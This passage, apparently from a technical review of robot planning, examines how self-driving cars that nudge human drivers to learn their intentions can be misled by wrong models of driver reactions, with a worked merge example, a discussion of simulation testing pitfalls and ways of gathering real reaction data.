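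*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also produces a set of forecasts for the robot's possible motions. Its network combines information about intentions from different periods, so it is worth checking whether later parts of the plan affect earlier predictions.

Mustafa and colleagues compared ways of using such a network by giving five planners the same version of SMART and running each 20 times on a motorway ramp. A planner whose predictions ignored its own plan had two collisions. One that conditioned its predictions only on its previous plan had five, and one that considered each candidate plan but kept only the most likely reaction had four. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the plan-conditioned planners' collisions to overestimating how cooperative drivers would be. Their full method, which keeps several possible reactions and lets their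 probabilities change along the plan, had no collisions. Twenty runs are too few to rank the planners reliably, but they show that conditioning on the plan does not guarantee safety.

The full method may also be overconfident. According to the printed equations, it samples possible futures from the network's probabilities, then weights each one by its probability again. If the network gives yielding a 70% chance, about 70% of the samples will show the driver yielding, and each of those will also carry more weight than a sample in which the driver does not yield. With many samples of a single choice, yielding would get 84% of the total weight.

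None of these changes adds deliberate probes to the training data. Tang and colleagues recommend a detector for plans unlike those in the data, so that a planner cannot exploit the network's errors. Such a detector might also reject many useful probes, because a car probing someone often moves in ways that ordinary drivers do not.

### A confident mistake

The merge example shows what can happen when the model is wrong. The car starts with a 60% belief that the driver yields, and its model predicts that non-yielding drivers slow after only 10% of nudges. Suppose that is true of only half of them, and the other half ease off in surprise after 90% of nudges, then close the gap. Overall, non-yielding drivers would slow after 50% of nudges.

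| | Car's forecast | Real drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the driver slows | 58% | 74% |
| Chance that a driver who slows will yield | 93% | 73% |
| Cost of merging ahead after the driver slows | 3.93 | 9.57 |
| Value of the information | 3.52 | 0.32 |
| Expected cost of nudging, then deciding | 7.48 | 10.68 |

The car nudges because it expects to do 2.52 better than if it merged behind, but on average it does 0.68 worse. It merges ahead of a non-yielding driver in 20% of encounters, five times as often as it expected. With the correct model it would skip the nudge, because the nudge has a penalty of 1 and the information is worth only 0.32. The nudge stops being worthwhile once non-yielding drivers slow more than about 42% of the time.

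Rewarding information gain makes the mistake harder to notice. The entropy of the car's belief falls by 0.55 bits on average, slightly more than the forecast 0.51, even though the reactions actually provide only 0.15 bits. A designer who checked only the car's certainty would conclude that probing worked better than expected.

A model can also undervalue a probe. If the car assumed the 50% figure when the truth was 10%, it would skip a nudge that would have saved 2.52. But planners choose the actions that score best, which favours overestimates. Suppose several probes are all worthless and the model's estimate for each is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average score is zero for a single probe, 0.5 for the better of two, and almost 1 for the best of ten. Searching over more probes makes the planner more likely to choose one that the model overvalues. Undervalued probes stay undervalued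 because the car never tries them, so it never observes the reactions that would correct its model.

### When the simulated drivers share the planner's model

If researchers test this car on simulated drivers who follow the car's own 90% and 10% figures, the average cost will be about 7.48, which is 25% lower than the cost of merging behind. With 600 runs, the number Qi and colleagues used for each controller, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7.0 to 8.0. More runs would narrow the interval around 7.48, even though the cost with real drivers is 10.68.

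The simulation also overstates the advantage of probing over not probing. A passive car merges behind at a cost of 10 with either set of drivers, so the wrong model improves the apparent performance of only the car that relies on the driver's reaction. Checking the car's confidence in the same simulator would not reveal the error, because 93% of simulated drivers yield when the car assigns a 93% probability to yielding.

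Qi and colleagues' comparison and Sadigh and colleagues' first tests were both of this kind. Such tests help find programming errors and estimate what a planner could achieve with a perfect model, but they cannot show whether the model is right.

Simulating the drivers with a different model from the planner's is a harder test. Wang, Lyu and Dolan gave their planner a noisily rational model and simulated the driver with traffic rules, and Mustafa and colleagues also tested their learned network against rule-based drivers. This exposes some errors, but not those caused by behaviour that both models leave out. Rule-based drivers, for example, do not take offence at a nudge or work out that the car backs off whenever they hold speed.

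### Doubting the model

A robot can treat its confidence in its model of a person as another hidden variable. Hu and colleagues describe 2018 work by Jaime Fisac and others in which a robot predicted people's actions with the noisily rational model while estimating how well that model fitted them. When someone's actions fit the model badly, the robot's predictions spread out and the robot leaves the person more room. In 2022, Ran Tian and others extended this work by adding game-theoretic models and having the robot infer the person's role in the game. In both methods, the robot predicts first and plans afterwards, so it does not choose actions to test its model.

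In the merge, let c be the probability that the 90% and 10% figures apply to this driver. With probability 1 − c, the driver slows half the time whatever their type, so the nudge reveals nothing about it. The expected cost of nudging and then deciding is 12.6 − 5.12c, as long as the car would still merge ahead after seeing the driver slow. The nudge therefore beats merging behind only if c is above about 0.51. At c = 0.7 the expected cost is 9.02, so the car still nudges but expects to save much less than it would at c = 1.

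One reaction barely changes this confidence. If the driver slows, c rises from 0.70 to 0.73. If the driver slows after each of two nudges, c rises to 0.82. If the driver slows after one and holds speed after the other, c falls to 0.46 and the car should stop testing. The method detects inconsistent drivers, but a driver who eases off after every nudge and then closes the gap looks consistent. The car then becomes more confident in both its model and its mistaken belief about the driver.

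Adding the missing type solves this problem. Suppose the car initially assigns a 60% probability to a yielding driver, 20% to an ordinary non-yielding one and 20% to one who eases off first. After the driver slows, the probability of yielding is 73%, which matches the real drivers in the example. The car can also predict that waiting another second would reveal whether the gap is closing. But someone has to think of that type in advance, and each addition makes the tree larger. In the freeway tests, it helped to assume a wide range of drivers, but that range did not include new kinds of reaction.

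Letting the hidden state drift, as Hu and Fisac do, helps the car recover when a driver changes or an early reading was misleading. After three nudges that each make the driver slow, a car that assumes a fixed type assigns a 99.9% probability to the driver being the type who yields. If the driver then holds speed, that probability falls only to 99.2%. If the car allows a 5% chance that the driver switches type before each nudge, the same reaction lowers it to 65%. Drift does not correct how the model interprets a reaction, so a car that mistakes easing off for a sign of yielding will keep doing so.

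### Collecting reactions to deliberate tests

The direct remedy is to have the car nudge people at random times and record what they do, so that its action no longer depends on whether the driver was already making room. Sadigh and colleagues' demonstrations had a similar advantage, because the other cars followed precomputed routes and did not react to the driver. Those routes were interventions in Tang and colleagues' sense, though they may not have included the close approaches a probing car would make.

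A small experiment could have found the error in the merge example. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 25 non-yielding drivers has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a rate of 10% with confidence. If 40% of drivers do not yield, reaching 25 of them takes about 63 nudges for a single combination of speed, gap and traffic density. Five levels of each make 125 combinations, which would require about 7,800 nudges unless the model can generalize from one combination to another.

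In racing, opponents expect to be challenged. Zhu, Busch and colleagues (2022), in *A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing*, trained their model on data from previous races between their car and an opponent whose strategy was unknown. In tests with one-tenth-scale cars, it performed significantly better than a simpler predictor. But the data record reactions to how the car drove in those races, so a planner that uses the model to overtake differently will create situations that the data don't cover.

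Few experiments have recorded how people react when a robot probes them. Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 study and the 2025 crowd study had 28 participants in total, all in simulators. In the more recent race-car and cooking trials, the partner followed a fixed rule or was one of the researchers. The trust planner's response model came from many more people, but its designers tried the deliberate failures only in simulation.

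People may also react differently once probing cars become common. A driver meeting one for the first time might brake in surprise, while someone who meets them every day might learn to bluff. Designers would then have to collect new data on how drivers react.
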